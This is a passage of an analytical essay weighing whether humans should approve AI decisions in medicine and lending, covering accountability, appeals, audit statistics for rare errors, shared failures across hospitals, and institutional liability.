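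Elish's argument doesn't defeat the case for a human decider. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be accountable in ways that serve justice. She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and after months of inquiry the blame fell on the manufacturer's software rather than on them. A supporter of human deciders can therefore reply that responsibility should match control. A radiologist would answer for ignoring a clear sign on a scan, and the hospital would answer for giving her 20 seconds to look at it.

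That reply is sound, but it weakens the case for human approval of every decision. If the hospital answers for the workload and the manufacturer for the software, the radiologist's signature adds accountability only for the part she controlled. Nor does an appeal require a human to have made the first decision, since a person with real authority could reconsider a loan that an AI refused. Green objects that relying on appeals puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know that they can appeal or can't afford to. Clear notices and free appeals might be enough for a refused loan, but a person has to approve an irreversible operation before it happens.

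### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different errors in mind. If an AI makes frequent, minor errors, a modest audit will find them and someone can correct them, as Price hopes. But if one decision in 10,000 is a fatal mistake, a random audit of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including even one. Checking every case gives a person the chance to intervene in time, but people are bad at noticing errors they almost never see. Neither method is reliable for rare, fatal errors, which favours Green's option of not using the system, or a design that rules out the fatal action.

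People also disagree about how much a human reviewer protects against failures that many sites share. If 500 hospitals each use the same AI on 10,000 scans a year, and it misreads one scan in 1,000 in the same way, each hospital has ten such errors and may see no pattern, although together they have 5,000. Buying different products may not help, because EchoNet and PanEcho came from different universities and still failed on the same two kinds of image. Independent human readers could add some variety, but only if they don't all defer to the software. Price's audits could find the pattern sooner than any single reader, provided hospitals pooled their results.

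The last disagreement is over whether an organisation can be accountable enough by itself. Green wants agency leaders to justify a system publicly, so that they can't later blame a clerk. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in The Lancet, similarly argues that relying on a human in the loop places responsibility on individuals and hides the institution's part. If accountability means paying compensation, correcting the fault and losing the right to use the system, a hospital can provide it, and probably better than one of its radiologists can. But if it means that someone who understood the case can explain the decision to the patient, an individual still has to be involved.

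Existing institutions mostly assume that a human makes the final decision. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes in its summary of the JAMA essay that regulation and liability presuppose a supervising human, and that the American payment system has no category for care without a clinician. A hospital that wanted to let AI read some scans alone would have to settle who gets paid for the reading and whom the patient can sue.
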